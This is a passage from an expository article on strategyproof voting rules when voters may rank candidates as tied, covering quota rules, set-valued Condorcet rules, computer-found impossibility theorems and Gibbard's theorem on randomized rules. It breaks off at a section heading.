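Indifference raises a similar question for Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that return a collective ranking. Arrow required that the collective order of two candidates depend only on how voters rank those two, and that a unanimous strict preference prevail. With at least three candidates, only dictatorships meet both conditions, but they need to follow only the dictator's strict preferences. In *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, Mossel and Tamuz (2009) work out how these rules can rank candidates the dictator ties. They compare the rules to chains of command in a company, where an indifferent chief executive passes the decision on.

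The chains cannot be arbitrary. If the chief executive is indifferent among *x*, *y* and *z* and a different deputy decides each pair, the deputies might put *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*, which is not a ranking. A majority vote of the employees can settle a pair only if the pair's position relative to all the other candidates is already fixed. Single-winner rules are less constrained, because the procedure can depend on the dictator's whole ballot. A majority vote can therefore settle the tie whenever the dictator has exactly two favourites.

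### Committees for two candidates

In this literature, a committee is a list of the groups of voters that can elect *a*. On strict rankings, a truthful rule that can elect either of two candidates needs just one such list. If a group is on the list, every larger group that contains it must be too. Under majority vote, the list contains every group of more than half the voters.

Voters need not have equal power. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou (2024), in *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice*, give the example of seven professors choosing between two job applicants, Ann and Bob. The two full professors have four votes each, the two associate professors two each and the three assistant professors one each, and eight of the 15 votes are enough to win. The department can reach the same result without always asking everyone. It asks the full professors first, and if they agree,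 their choice wins. If they disagree, their votes cancel out and it does the same with the associate professors, then with two of the assistants, and finally lets the third assistant decide.

An indifferent voter can leave such a procedure without a result. For example, if every pair of professors disagrees and the last assistant is indifferent, Ann and Bob tie with seven votes each. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou extend their method to indifferent voters, but say they know of no characterisation of the rules that are both neutral and truthful in that setting.

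Voting by extended committees handles indifference by using a separate list of groups for each possible set of voters who have a preference. If nobody has a preference, a fixed candidate wins. Otherwise, *a* wins if its supporters form a group on the relevant list, and *b* wins if they do not. In Lahiri and Pramanik's definition, the lists must meet four conditions.

- Each list contains at least one group, but never the empty group.
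- If a group is on a list, so is every larger group of voters with a preference that contains it.
- If *a* wins against the opposition of some voter, *a* still wins when that voter becomes indifferent.
- If *a* loses despite the support of some voter, *a* still loses when that voter becomes indifferent.

The first two conditions make the rule efficient, because a candidate wins if it has supporters and its rival has none. The last two ensure that nobody with a preference gains by claiming to be indifferent. These last two would fail, for instance, if *a* needed three votes when all three voters had a preference but only one if anyone was indifferent. With two supporters and one opponent, *a* would lose, but either supporter could make *a* win by claiming to be indifferent. Larsson and Svensson proved that, for two candidates, extended committees are the only truthful and efficient rules.

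Lahiri and Pramanik show that the conditions need not separately rule out false support for the other candidate. Suppose a voter who prefers *a* gets *b* by voting honestly and *a* by voting for *b*. If reporting indifference would elect *a*, this voter could also gain by claiming indifference. If it would elect *b*, a voter who truly preferred *b* could gain by claiming indifference, because an honest vote for *b* elects *a*. With two candidates, then, a rule is truthful exactly when no voter with a preference can gain by claiming to have none. If the rule treats abstainers as indifferent, this means that no voter can gain by abstaining.

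### Truthful rules that are not efficient

When rankings are strict, a truthful rule that can elect either of two candidates is efficient. As in step 1 of the proof above, a winning candidate keeps winning as voters switch to it one at a time, so it wins when everyone prefers it.

This argument still works when voters may be indifferent, but efficiency is now a stronger requirement. If some voters prefer *b* and all the others are indifferent, an efficient rule must elect *b*. Lahiri and Pramanik give a simple rule that elects *a* unless voter 1 prefers *b*. The rule is truthful because voter 1 always gets a favourite and the others have no influence. But it is not efficient, because *a* wins even when voter 1 is indifferent and everyone else prefers *b*.

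They characterise all truthful rules that can elect either candidate, including inefficient ones. These rules supplement the extended committees with a second kind of list. This list contains the groups whose shared indifference is enough to elect a default candidate. In the example, the default is *a*, and any group that includes voter 1 is on the list. An efficient rule uses the default only when every voter is indifferent.

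Voters can express indifference by abstaining or, on Indian ballots, by choosing "none of the above". Lahiri and Pramanik's main argument against always requiring efficiency is that an efficient rule bases the outcome only on voters who have a preference, which they consider undesirable when very many voters are indifferent.

This overstates how much efficiency excludes indifferent voters. An efficient rule could require *a* to win three votes out of five when all five voters have a preference, but three out of three when two are indifferent. Efficiency fixes the result only if everyone who has a preference agrees. The argument is stronger in that case, since under efficiency a single supporter decides an election in which a million people are indifferent. But if those people are truly indifferent, none of them loses when the supporter's candidate wins. The case for overruling the supporter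 is better if people left their ballots blank for another reason, such as lacking information or disliking both candidates while still finding one worse.

### Quotas and how they count indifferent voters

The rules become much simpler if they must treat all voters alike. Lahiri and Pramanik show that a rule for two candidates is truthful, anonymous and able to elect either one exactly when it is a certain kind of quota rule, which has a default candidate and a threshold, *k*. If the default is *a*, the rule works as follows.

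1. If at least *k* voters are indifferent, *a* wins.
2. If exactly *k* − 1 voters are indifferent, *a* needs one vote.
3. Each further voter with a preference either leaves the number of votes that *a* needs unchanged or raises it by one.

If the default is *b*, the same description applies with the candidates exchanged.

These restrictions are needed to keep the rule truthful. If *a* needed two votes in step 2, *a*'s only supporter could make *a* win by claiming indifference, which would bring the number of indifferent voters up to *k*. If one more voter with a preference could raise the quota by two, a supporter of *a* would sometimes do better to claim indifference. If the quota could fall, a supporter of *b* would sometimes do better to claim indifference.

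The table gives the number of votes that *a* needs under five of these rules when there are five voters. The columns show how many of the five voters have a preference.

| Rule | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | How an indifferent voter counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority after ties are broken by name | 3 | 2 | 1 | *a* wins | *a* wins | *a* wins | As a vote for *a* |
| Majority of voters with a preference, equal counts go to *a* | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | *a* wins | For neither candidate |
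| *a* wins if it has any supporter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | *a* wins | For neither candidate |
| *a* must lead by at least two votes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | *b* wins | *b* wins | For neither candidate |
| *a* needs the support of all five voters | 5 | *b* wins | *b* wins | *b* wins | *b* wins | *b* wins | As a vote for *b* |

A quota rule is efficient exactly when *k* equals the number of voters, so that the default takes effect only if everyone is indifferent. The second and third rules in the table meet this condition, but the first, which breaks ties by name, does not. Requiring a lead of two votes counts indifferent voters for neither side, but it is still inefficient because a lone supporter of *a* cannot produce such a lead.

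The third rule is one of the consensus rules that Manjunath studied. Unlike majority vote, it also ensures that a change in one voter's preference never benefits some of the other voters while harming others. Suppose three voters prefer *a*, two prefer *b*, and one supporter of *a* switches to *b*. Under majority vote, *b* now wins, so the two original supporters of *b* gain and the two remaining supporters of *a* lose. Lahiri and Pramanik find that, with at least three voters, a quota rule with this property must elect the same candidate whenever both candidates have supporters.

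Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020), in *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice*, describe the same rules as a sequence of ordinary quotas. In their example, 11 people decide whether to replace the status quo, *b*, with *a*. The first quota is five, so *a* wins with at least five supporters and *b* wins with at least seven. On strict ballots, one of these must happen. If some voters are indifferent, both alternatives may fall short, and a second quota of two then applies, so *a* wins with at least two supporters and *b* wins otherwise.

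Every anonymous and truthful rule for two candidates is a sequence of this kind. Counting rules that always elect the same candidate, there are *n* + 2 such rules for *n* voters with strict rankings and 2^(*n* + 1) when voters may be indifferent. For 11 voters, allowing indifference raises the number from 13 to 4,096. Only the first quota matters on strict ballots, so many rules that differ when some voters are indifferent give identical results when none are.

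### Two possible winners among more candidates

If only *a* and *b* can win but *c* is also on the ballot, a list of winning groups does not always fully describe a truthful rule, because how voters rank *c* can affect who wins. Basile and colleagues give a formula that covers every truthful rule with two possible winners.

The formula uses an ordered list of tests. Each test names some voters, who may be none, and gives each of them a particular ballot on which *a* and *b* are tied. It also lists which groups of the remaining voters are strong enough to elect *a*. The test elects *a* if two conditions hold:

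- the remaining voters who prefer *a* form one of these groups;
- every named voter either submits the given ballot or prefers *a*.

The test elects *b* if the remaining voters who prefer *b* are strong enough to block *a*, and every named voter either submits the given ballot or prefers *b*. If the test elects neither candidate, the next test applies. If no test elects a candidate, a default candidate wins.

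Two tests are enough for the earlier example in which voter 1's ranking of *c* changes the winner. In the first, voter 1's ballot is {*a*, *b*}, *c* and voter 2 decides the winner. In the second, voter 1's ballot is *c*, {*a*, *b*} and *b* wins whatever voter 2 prefers. The default is *a*, which wins, for example, if voter 1 ranks *c* last and both voters are indifferent between *a* and *b*. When Basile and colleagues published the formula in 2020, they knew of no equivalent for three or more possible winners when voters may be indifferent.

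## Truthful rules that return a set of winners

A rule can return every candidate left tied in the outcome and leave the final choice to a later step. This lets it treat all voters and all candidates alike. Whether a voter can gain by lying depends on what the voter knows about the later step. When ballots are strict rankings, several attractive rules are truthful for voters who know nothing about that step. Most of these rules stop being truthful when ballots may contain ties, and those that remain truthful tend to return large sets of winners.

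### What voters know about the later choice

In the opening election, each of the three candidates has one first-place vote. Suppose plurality returns all candidates with the most first-place votes. Honest ballots give {*a*, *b*, *c*}, but if voter 3, whose true ranking is *c*, *b*, *a*, puts *b* first, the result is {*b*}.

If everyone knows that alphabetical order will settle the tie, voter 3 gains by lying, as before. The rule and the known name order together form a single-winner rule, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. If voter 3 does not know the order, lying is risky, because the tie-break might have picked *c*.

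To decide whether a voter gains by lying, theorists need a way to compare sets of winners. Two common ways are named after Jerry Kelly and Peter Fishburn.

In Kelly's sense, a set *X* is better than a set *Y* for a voter if the voter likes every candidate in *X* at least as much as every candidate in *Y*, and likes some candidate in *X* more than some candidate in *Y*. This suits voters who know nothing about how a winner will later be picked from the set, because they cannot end up worse off with *X*, whichever candidate is picked from each set.

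Fishburn's comparison makes allowance for candidates who are in both sets. *X* is better than *Y* if two conditions hold, with at least one strict preference among the comparisons:

- the voter likes every candidate who is only in *X* at least as much as every candidate in *Y*;
- the voter likes every candidate in *X* at least as much as every candidate who is only in *Y*.

This suits voters who know that a fixed order, such as a name order or a chair's ranking, will settle the tie, but do not know which order. If a fixed order picks different candidates from the two sets, at least one of those candidates belongs to only one set, so the two conditions cover every case where the two picks differ.

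The table shows both comparisons for a voter who ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, along with a draw that gives each member of the set an equal chance of winning.

| Sets | Kelly | Fishburn | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} and {*a*, *b*} | First is better | First is better | First is better |
| {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*} | No verdict | First is better | First is better |
| {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*} | No verdict | No verdict | First is better |
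| {*b*} and {*a*, *c*} | No verdict | No verdict | Depends on the voter's values |

A rule is truthful in Kelly's or Fishburn's sense if no voter can get a better set, in that sense, by lying. Fishburn's standard is stricter than Kelly's because it compares more sets. The standard for ties settled by an even draw is stricter still, so an impossibility theorem for Fishburn's standard also applies to even draws.

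Both standards are lenient because they count a lie against a rule only if the lie cannot backfire, so a voter with a good guess about the order may still want to lie. A rule can even meet Kelly's standard while eliminating very few candidates. With five candidates and strict rankings, any rule that always returns at least four of them is truthful in Kelly's sense, because no two of its possible results are comparable.

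### Feldman's example

Brandt, Saile and Stricker use an example by Allan Feldman to show that the two standards differ. The Pareto rule returns every candidate that no other candidate dominates. Voter 1 ranks the candidates *a*, {*b*, *c*}, and voter 2 ranks them {*b*, *c*}, *a*. No candidate dominates another, so the rule returns {*a*, *b*, *c*}.

If voter 1 falsely reports *a*, *b*, *c*, then *b* appears to dominate *c*, and the rule returns {*a*, *b*}. Voter 1 gains in Fishburn's sense. If a chair breaks ties with the order *c*, *a*, *b*, the lie changes the winner from *c* to *a*. Under every other order, voter 1 likes the old and new winners equally. The lie also helps voter 1 under an even draw, because it raises the chance of *a* from 1/3 to 1/2.

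Voter 1 has not gained in Kelly's sense. If the later step follows no fixed order, it might pick *a* from the honest result and *b* after the lie.

### Condorcet rules on strict rankings

A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate head to head, meaning that more voters prefer the winner to the rival than the reverse. A Condorcet rule elects the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one. Some elections have no Condorcet winner, and four well-known Condorcet rules differ in what they return in those cases.

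- The top cycle contains every candidate from whom a chain of head-to-head wins or draws leads to each of the others.
- The uncovered set leaves out every candidate that another one covers. One candidate covers another if it beats that candidate and everyone that candidate beats, and loses only to candidates who beat both.
- The minimal covering set is the smallest set whose members cover every outsider, when each outsider is compared only with the members of the set.
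- The essential set comes from a game in which two players each name a candidate, and the player whose candidate wins head to head scores a point off the other. It contains every candidate that a player names with positive probability in some equilibrium.

On strict rankings, all four rules are truthful in Kelly's sense, but plurality is not. In the earlier five-voter election, the fifth voter, who ranks the candidates *c*, *b*, *a*, can change the result from {*a*, *b*} to {*b*} by falsely voting for *b*. That result is better for this voter in Kelly's sense.

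*Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (Brandt, 2010) traces most of these positive results to one property. A rule is set-monotonic if the winning set stays the same whenever a voter moves a losing candidate down. To see why this makes a rule truthful on strict rankings, suppose a voter's lie changes the result from *Y* to a set *X* that the voter prefers in Kelly's sense. Let *x* be the voter's least favourite member of *X*. A third ballot ranks *x* and everyone the voter truly prefers to *x* on top, in the order of the false ballot, and everyone else below, in their true order.

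1. Compared with the honest ballot, the third ballot only rearranges *x* and the candidates above it. None of them except *x* can be in *Y*, and *x* was the lowest of them, so no winner moves down. The result is still *Y*.
2. Compared with the false ballot, the third ballot only moves down candidates that the voter truly ranks below *x*. None of them is in *X*, so the result is still *X*.

One ballot cannot give two results, so no such lie exists. The uncovered set is not set-monotonic, but Brandt shows that it is truthful too. It always contains the minimal covering set, and one rule elects a single winner exactly when the other does.

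Fewer rules pass Fishburn's test. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions*, by Brandt and Brill, shows that on strict rankings the top cycle, the Pareto rule and the omninomination rule, which returns every candidate with a first place, pass. The minimal covering set and the essential set, which they call the bipartisan set, fail.

### How a tied ballot undoes these results

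Step 1 of that proof fails when the voter ties several members of *Y* with *x*, because the third ballot may then move one winner below another. In a small example, voter 1 ranks {*a*, *b*}, *c*; voter 2 ranks *b*, *c*, *a*; and voter 3 ranks *c*, *a*, *b*.

If the name order completes voter 1's ballot as *a*, *b*, *c*, then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*. All four Condorcet rules return {*a*, *b*, *c*}. If voter 1 instead reports *b*, *a*, *c*, then *b* beats both rivals and wins alone. Voter 1 gains in Kelly's sense, because *b* is one of their favourites and *c* can no longer win. The same lie would not count as a gain for a voter who truly ranked the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, since it might replace *a* with *b*.

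So breaking ties by candidate name preserves truthfulness in Gibbard's sense but can destroy it in Kelly's. Under the top cycle, the same lie also works if the tie is left unbroken. Voter 1 then counts for neither side between *a* and *b*, so they draw, and the top cycle still returns all three candidates.

The reason is that a voter with ties can compare more sets. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) proves that on a strict ranking, two different sets that are comparable in Kelly's sense have at most one candidate in common. With ties, comparable sets can share several candidates, provided the voter ranks those candidates equally.

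Brandt proved that no Condorcet rule is truthful in Kelly's sense on weak rankings with three or more candidates. For three candidates, the proof uses nine voters. Two voters have each of the rankings {*b*, *c*}, *a*; {*a*, *c*}, *b*; and {*a*, *b*}, *c*. One voter has each of the rankings *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*. The rule must return at least one candidate, and the ballots are symmetric, so we can assume the result includes *b*.

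Two voters rank *b* last and are indifferent between *a* and *c*. If both report *a*, *c*, *b*, then *a* beats *b* by four votes to three and beats *c* by five to four, so *a* must win alone. The voters can switch to this ballot one at a time. If the first switch removes *b* from the winning set, the first voter gains, because every remaining winner is a favourite. If *b* stays in the set, we can treat the first voter's new ballot as honest. The second voter then gains by switching, because the result becomes {*a*}.

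Brandt's construction needs three voters per candidate. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer later found that four voters in total are enough whenever there are at least three candidates.

The problem arises because voters can misreport their ties. If everyone knows in advance which candidates each voter ranks equally, and ballots must respect this, Brandt's positive result still holds. This is the case for the flatmates who care only about their own rooms, since none of them can credibly claim to prefer one allotment over another that gives them the same room.

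### Two impossibility theorems found by computer

Brandt, Saile and Stricker proved two theorems for weak rankings, and these cover more than Condorcet rules. Both apply to all elections with at least three candidates and three voters.

- No anonymous and efficient rule is truthful in Fishburn's sense.
- No efficient rule that uses only majority margins is truthful in Kelly's sense. The margin between two candidates is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second.

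The theorem on anonymous rules shows that keeping the name order secret is not enough to make an efficient and anonymous rule truthful. In some election, a voter can lie in a way that helps under some orders and hurts under none. The theorem on margins covers many familiar methods, including Borda's rule. Brandt, Saile and Stricker (2022), in *Strategyproof social choice when preferences and outcomes may contain ties*, extend its interpretation to any deterministic tie-break unknown to voters.

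The proof about margins is short enough to follow in full, and tied ballots carry it. Suppose a rule met all the conditions.

1. Let the ballots be *a*, *b*, *c*; *c*, *a*, *b*; and *b*, *c*, *a*. By symmetry, suppose the result includes *b*.
2. Change voter 3's ballot to *b*, {*a*, *c*}. The result must still include *b*. Otherwise a voter who truly had this ranking would get only last choices, and could bring *b* back by reporting *b*, *c*, *a*.
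3. Now let voter 2 report {*a*, *c*}, *b* and voter 3 report *b*, *c*, *a*. The tie between *a* and *c* has moved from one voter to the other, but every margin is the same, so the result still includes *b*.
4. Change voter 2's ballot to *a*, *c*, *b*. The result must still include *b*, or a voter who truly ranked the candidates {*a*, *c*}, *b* could get rid of their last choice with this lie.
5. Finally, let voter 1 keep the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* while the other two are indifferent among all the candidates. The margins are again unchanged, so the result includes *b*. But *a* dominates *b*, so the rule is not efficient.

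The theorem on anonymous rules is much harder to prove. If the rule must also be neutral, two voters and three elections are enough for a proof.

1. With ballots *a*, *b*, *c* and *b*, *a*, *c*, fairness requires the rule to include both *a* and *b* or neither. Both dominate *c*, so the result is {*a*, *b*}.
2. Change voter 2's ballot to {*b*, *c*}, *a*. Efficiency still excludes *c*. If the result were {*a*}, voter 2 could improve it to {*a*, *b*} by going back to *b*, *a*, *c*. If it were {*b*}, a voter 2 who truly had the ranking *b*, *a*, *c* could gain by faking the tie. The result is therefore {*a*, *b*}.
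3. Change voter 1's ballot to *a*, {*b*, *c*}, which gives Feldman's example. Neutrality requires both *b* and *c* or neither. If both are in, voter 1 gains by reporting *a*, *b*, *c* and getting {*a*, *b*}. If neither is in, the result is {*a*}, and a voter who truly ranked the candidates *a*, *b*, *c* in the second election could get it by faking a tie.

Brandt, Saile and Stricker used a computer to study the case where neutrality is not required. Three voters with three candidates can cast 455 different collections of ballots if it does not matter who cast which. A rule can assign any of seven winning sets to each collection, so there are about 3.3 × 10^384 possible rules. Instead of trying them one by one, the researchers wrote the conditions as a single logical formula and ran a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make such a formula true. No assignment makes this formula true,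 so no rule meets all the conditions.

They then searched for a small part of the formula that was contradictory on its own, and found one that involves 21 collections of ballots and applies truthfulness 89 times. Another program showed that any proof of this form needs at least 19 collections, so none can be much simpler.

A mistake in the program that wrote the formula could have invalidated the result, so the researchers rebuilt the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every step against the basic definitions. *The Incompatibility of Fishburn-Strategyproofness and Pareto-Efficiency* (Brandt, Eberl and colleagues, 2018) presents the checked proof, which also covers larger elections. Given a suitable rule for a larger election, one could apply it to three voters and three candidates by adding voters who are indifferent among everyone and candidates whom all the original voters rank last.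 Since no suitable rule exists for three voters and three candidates, none exists for larger elections either.

Each condition in the theorem on anonymous rules is necessary. The Pareto rule meets all of them except truthfulness in Fishburn's sense. Serial dictatorship fails only anonymity, and the rule that always returns every candidate fails only efficiency. If efficiency only requires excluding a candidate when all voters strictly prefer another, the rule that returns every candidate ranked first by at least one voter meets all the conditions.

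### Why truthful rules return large sets

Kelly's standard allows more truthful rules, but Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer show that many of them have to return candidates with little support. They prove one result for each of three broad classes of rules on weak rankings.

**Rules that use only positions** depend on how many candidates each voter places above and level with a candidate, but not on which candidates those are. They include plurality and all other scoring rules. None of them is both efficient and truthful in Kelly's sense when there are at least four candidates and three voters, or at least five candidates and two voters.

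One election shows part of the reason. Voter 1 has the ranking {*a*, *b*}, {*c*, *d*}, voter 2 has {*c*, *d*}, {*a*, *b*}, and voter 3 has *a*, {*b*, *c*, *d*}. Here *a* dominates *b*. If *b* and *c* swap places on the first two ballots, each candidate has the same positions across the three ballots as before, but *a* now dominates *c*. Swapping *b* and *d* instead makes *a* dominate *d*. An efficient rule that returns the same winners in all three elections must exclude *b*, *c* and *d*, so neither of voter 2's favourites wins. The rest of the proof shows that a truthful and efficient rule of this class would have to include a favourite of every voter.

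Some rules use only pairwise support, which is the number of voters who prefer one candidate to another. If such a rule is efficient and truthful in Kelly's sense, and there are at least three candidates, the winners always include at least one favourite of every voter. In an election with 1,000 voters, a candidate whom one voter ranks alone in first place would be among the winners even if the other 999 ranked that candidate last.

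The proof starts from a rule that sometimes ignores a voter's favourites. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer show that any group containing all voters but one could dictate the result by all casting the same ballot. They extend this to all groups that leave out two voters, then three, and so on, by using ties to exchange preferences between voters. Eventually two groups with no voters in common, each with at most half the voters, could both make their own favourite the only winner, which is impossible.

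With at least three candidates and four voters, any rule that is truthful in Kelly's sense and lets every candidate win alone must sometimes return a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses head to head against every other. This holds even for rules that are neither anonymous nor efficient. For example, a dictatorship returns a Condorcet loser when all the other voters rank the dictator's favourite last.

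None of the three results holds on strict rankings. For example, the uncovered set uses only pairwise support and is efficient and truthful on those rankings, but it can leave out a voter's favourite. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer note that most of their arguments could be adapted to strict rankings by assuming a much stricter standard of truthfulness. Allowing ties therefore has a similar effect to assuming that voters are more willing to lie.

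### What remains possible

Feldman proved in 1979 that the Pareto rule is truthful in Kelly's sense even on weak rankings. Its result always includes one of each voter's favourites, because only another favourite can dominate a favourite. A voter could therefore gain by lying only if the lie replaced a result containing some less-liked candidate *x* with one made up entirely of favourites. After the lie, some winner *y* must dominate *x*, so all the other voters like *y* at least as much as *x*. But the voter truly prefers *y* to *x*, so *y* would have dominated *x* under the honest ballots too, and *x* would not have been in the result.

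The omninomination rule is also truthful in Kelly's sense on weak rankings, and so is the rule that returns only the first-ranked candidates that no other candidate dominates. All of these rules tend to return large sets when the electorate is divided.

Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer make the Pareto rule somewhat more decisive by also letting *a* eliminate *b* when all voters but one have *a* among their favourites, at least two voters prefer *a* to *b*, and at most one prefers *b* to *a*. The resulting rule is anonymous, efficient and truthful in Kelly's sense, and a lone dissenter can no longer force a candidate into the result. When more than half the voters share one or more favourites, every rule with these three properties must include at least one of them in the result. The smallest group size that guarantees this is an open question.

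Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer report that four Condorcet rules also keep some protection against manipulation even with ties. Under the top cycle, the uncovered set, the minimal covering set and the essential set, no voter can gain in Kelly's sense by abstaining, so a voter who wants to manipulate these rules has to submit a false ballot.

Recent work assumes that voters know more about how the final winner will be chosen from the set. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) studies rules that pick the winning set by lottery and must choose a set with certainty if every voter likes it best. If voters may hold any beliefs about the candidates' relative chances in the final choice, the only truthful rules draw one voter with fixed probabilities and elect that voter's favourite. If voters expect equal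 chances, a truthful rule can also draw two voters and return both their favourites. With exactly three candidates and at least four voters, there are further truthful rules. All these results assume that no voter values two candidates equally.

In other settings, such as electing a committee, the set is the final outcome and there is no tie to break. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (2026) considers candidates arranged along a line, where each voter has a least-liked point and prefers candidates further from it on either side. Under two conditions, one on how voters compare sets and one on which candidates can be chosen, a truthful rule consists of two linked decisions about whether to include the candidate at each end of the line.

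## Truthful rules that use chance, and why their description fails with ties

Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether voters can manipulate a rule that returns a set of winners without specifying how the final winner is picked. If the final winner is drawn at random, the rule's outcomes are lotteries. For strict rankings, Gibbard found a description that covers every truthful ordinal rule that uses chance. When voters may tie candidates, some truthful rules do not fit that description.

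### Gibbard's theorem for strict rankings

The theorem builds all truthful rules from two simple types, which Gibbard calls unilateral and duple.

- A one-voter rule depends on the ballot of a single fixed voter. Dictatorship is an example, and so is a rule that elects voter 1's first or second choice with probability 1/2 each.
- A two-candidate rule can elect only two fixed candidates. An example is a majority vote between *a* and *b* that ignores how voters rank *c*.

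An ordinal rule for strict rankings is truthful exactly when it is a mixture of truthful one-voter and two-candidate rules. A mixture picks one of its component rules at random, with fixed probabilities, and applies it.

Random dictatorship is a mixture of dictatorships. Another of Gibbard's examples is a rule that draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. In the opening election, *b* beats *a*, *c* beats *b* and *a* beats *c*, so each candidate wins with probability 1/3. If voter 3, whose true ranking is *c*, *b*, *a*, falsely puts *b* first, *b* also beats *c*. All of *c*'s probability then moves to *b*, whom voter 3 likes less.

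Mixtures are truthful because the ballots do not affect the draw, and honesty is at least as good as lying whatever the result of the draw. A truthful rule stays truthful when the name order is drawn at random for the same reason.

Showing that there are no other truthful rules is harder. Gibbard's proof starts from the fact that when a voter moves *y* up past its neighbour *x*, a truthful rule can only shift probability from *x* to *y*. If voter 1 makes this swap, the amount shifted does not depend on how voter 2 ranks other pairs of candidates.

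1. If voter 2 swaps two neighbours other than *x* and *y*, at least one of *x* and *y* is not involved.
2. Voter 2's swap leaves that candidate's probability unchanged, whether voter 1 has already swapped *x* and *y* or not.
3. Voter 1's swap therefore changes that candidate's probability by the same amount either way. Since *y* gains exactly what *x* loses, the amount that shifts is the same too.

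The amount can therefore depend only on voter 1's ballot and on how the other voters rank *x* against *y*. Gibbard shows that this amount is the sum of a term that depends only on voter 1's ballot and a term that depends only on how all the voters rank *x* against *y*. The terms for single ballots make up the one-voter rules, and the terms for pairs make up the two-candidate rules.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows. A rule without chance can only be a mixture of copies of itself, because a component that elected a different candidate would introduce chance. So on strict rankings, a truthful rule without chance must be a one-voter rule or a two-candidate rule.

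### Why efficiency leaves only random dictatorship

With at least three candidates and strict rankings, random dictatorship is the only anonymous truthful rule that never elects a Pareto-dominated candidate. Gibbard credits the main step to Hugo Sonnenschein.

1. An efficient mixture cannot include a two-candidate rule. If every voter prefers *c* to both *a* and *b*, a rule that can elect only *a* or *b* must elect a dominated candidate.
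2. Suppose the mixture includes a one-voter rule that sometimes elects *y* although its voter prefers *x*. If all the other voters also prefer *x* to *y*, the rule still sometimes elects *y*, which *x* now dominates. Every one-voter rule in the mixture must therefore be a dictatorship.
3. Anonymity requires the mixture to pick each voter with the same probability.

Random dictatorship never elects a compromise candidate who is nobody's favourite. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) gives the example of 1,000 voters who all have different favourites but agree on the second-best candidate, who has no chance of winning.

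Allowing a dominated candidate a small chance of winning does not reduce a truthful rule's reliance on dictatorships much. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) proves that if a truthful rule for *m* candidates gives a dominated candidate a probability of at most (1 − ε)/*m*, then it is a mixture in which dictatorships have a total weight of at least ε. With four candidates and a limit of 5%, that weight is at least 80%.

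### Two families that treat voters and candidates alike

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use two families of mixtures that are anonymous and neutral on strict rankings.

- A top-*q* rule draws a voter uniformly at random and elects one of that voter's *q* favourite candidates, each with probability 1/*q*. If *q* is 1, this is random dictatorship.
- A threshold-*q* rule draws two candidates uniformly at random and asks every voter to choose between them. A candidate with at least *q* votes wins, and a coin toss decides if neither has that many. The threshold is always more than half the number of voters.

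Both families include the rule that ignores the ballots and gives every candidate the same chance of winning. It is the top-*q* rule when *q* is the number of candidates, and the threshold-*q* rule when *q* is one more than the number of voters, because no candidate can then reach the threshold.

In the 1970s, Salvador Barberà described the same rules by weights. A rule based on ranks has weights *a*₁ ≥ *a*₂ ≥ … ≥ *a*ₘ ≥ 0 that add up to 1. It draws a voter at random and elects that voter's *k*th choice with probability *a*ₖ. The weights must not increase down the ranking, because a voter whose second choice had a better chance than the first would swap the two on the ballot.

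A rule based on vote counts has weights *b*₀ ≤ *b*₁ ≤ … ≤ *b*ₙ between 0 and 1, where *n* is the number of voters. It draws two candidates, and a candidate with *s* votes wins with probability *b*ₛ. Since the other candidate has *n* − *s* votes, *b*ₛ and *b*ₙ₋ₛ must add up to 1.

The table gives the weights of both families for three voters and three candidates.

| Rule | Weights for first, second and third choice | Weights for 0, 1, 2 and 3 votes |
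|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1, 0, 0 | |
| Top 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | |
| Top 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | |
| Threshold 2 | | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Threshold 3 | | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1 |
| Threshold 4 | | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

Mixing these rules produces every permitted list of weights. For example, the rank weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 result from using the top-1 rule with probability 1/6, the top-2 rule with probability 1/3 and the top-3 rule with probability 1/2. In general, the top-*q* rule is used with probability *q*(*a*_q − *a*_{q+1}), counting the weight after the last one as 0.

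By Barberà's theorem, as Brandt and colleagues state it, a rule for strict rankings is truthful, anonymous and neutral exactly when it is a mixture of a rule based on ranks and a rule based on vote counts. Equivalently, the rule is a mixture of top-*q* and threshold-*q* rules. The corollary in Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen lists only the top-*q* rules, evidently by mistake, since their later calculations use both families.

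Some rules can be described by both rank weights and vote-count weights. One such rule draws a voter and two candidates at random, and elects whichever of the two the voter prefers. With three candidates, the voter's first choice is in the pair with probability 2/3 and then always wins, while the second choice wins only against the third, so the rank weights are 2/3, 1/3, 0. The rule also has vote-count weights because, once a pair is drawn, a candidate with *s* of the *n* votes against its rival wins with probability *s*/*n*. Brandt and colleagues call it the randomized Borda rule, because each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to its Borda score.

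The threshold rules allow more compromise than random dictatorship. With the lowest threshold, a Condorcet winner wins whenever the rule draws it, which happens with probability 2/*m* with *m* candidates. Brandt and colleagues prove that, with at least three voters and three candidates, no truthful rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a higher probability of winning.

### Serial dictatorship is not a mixture

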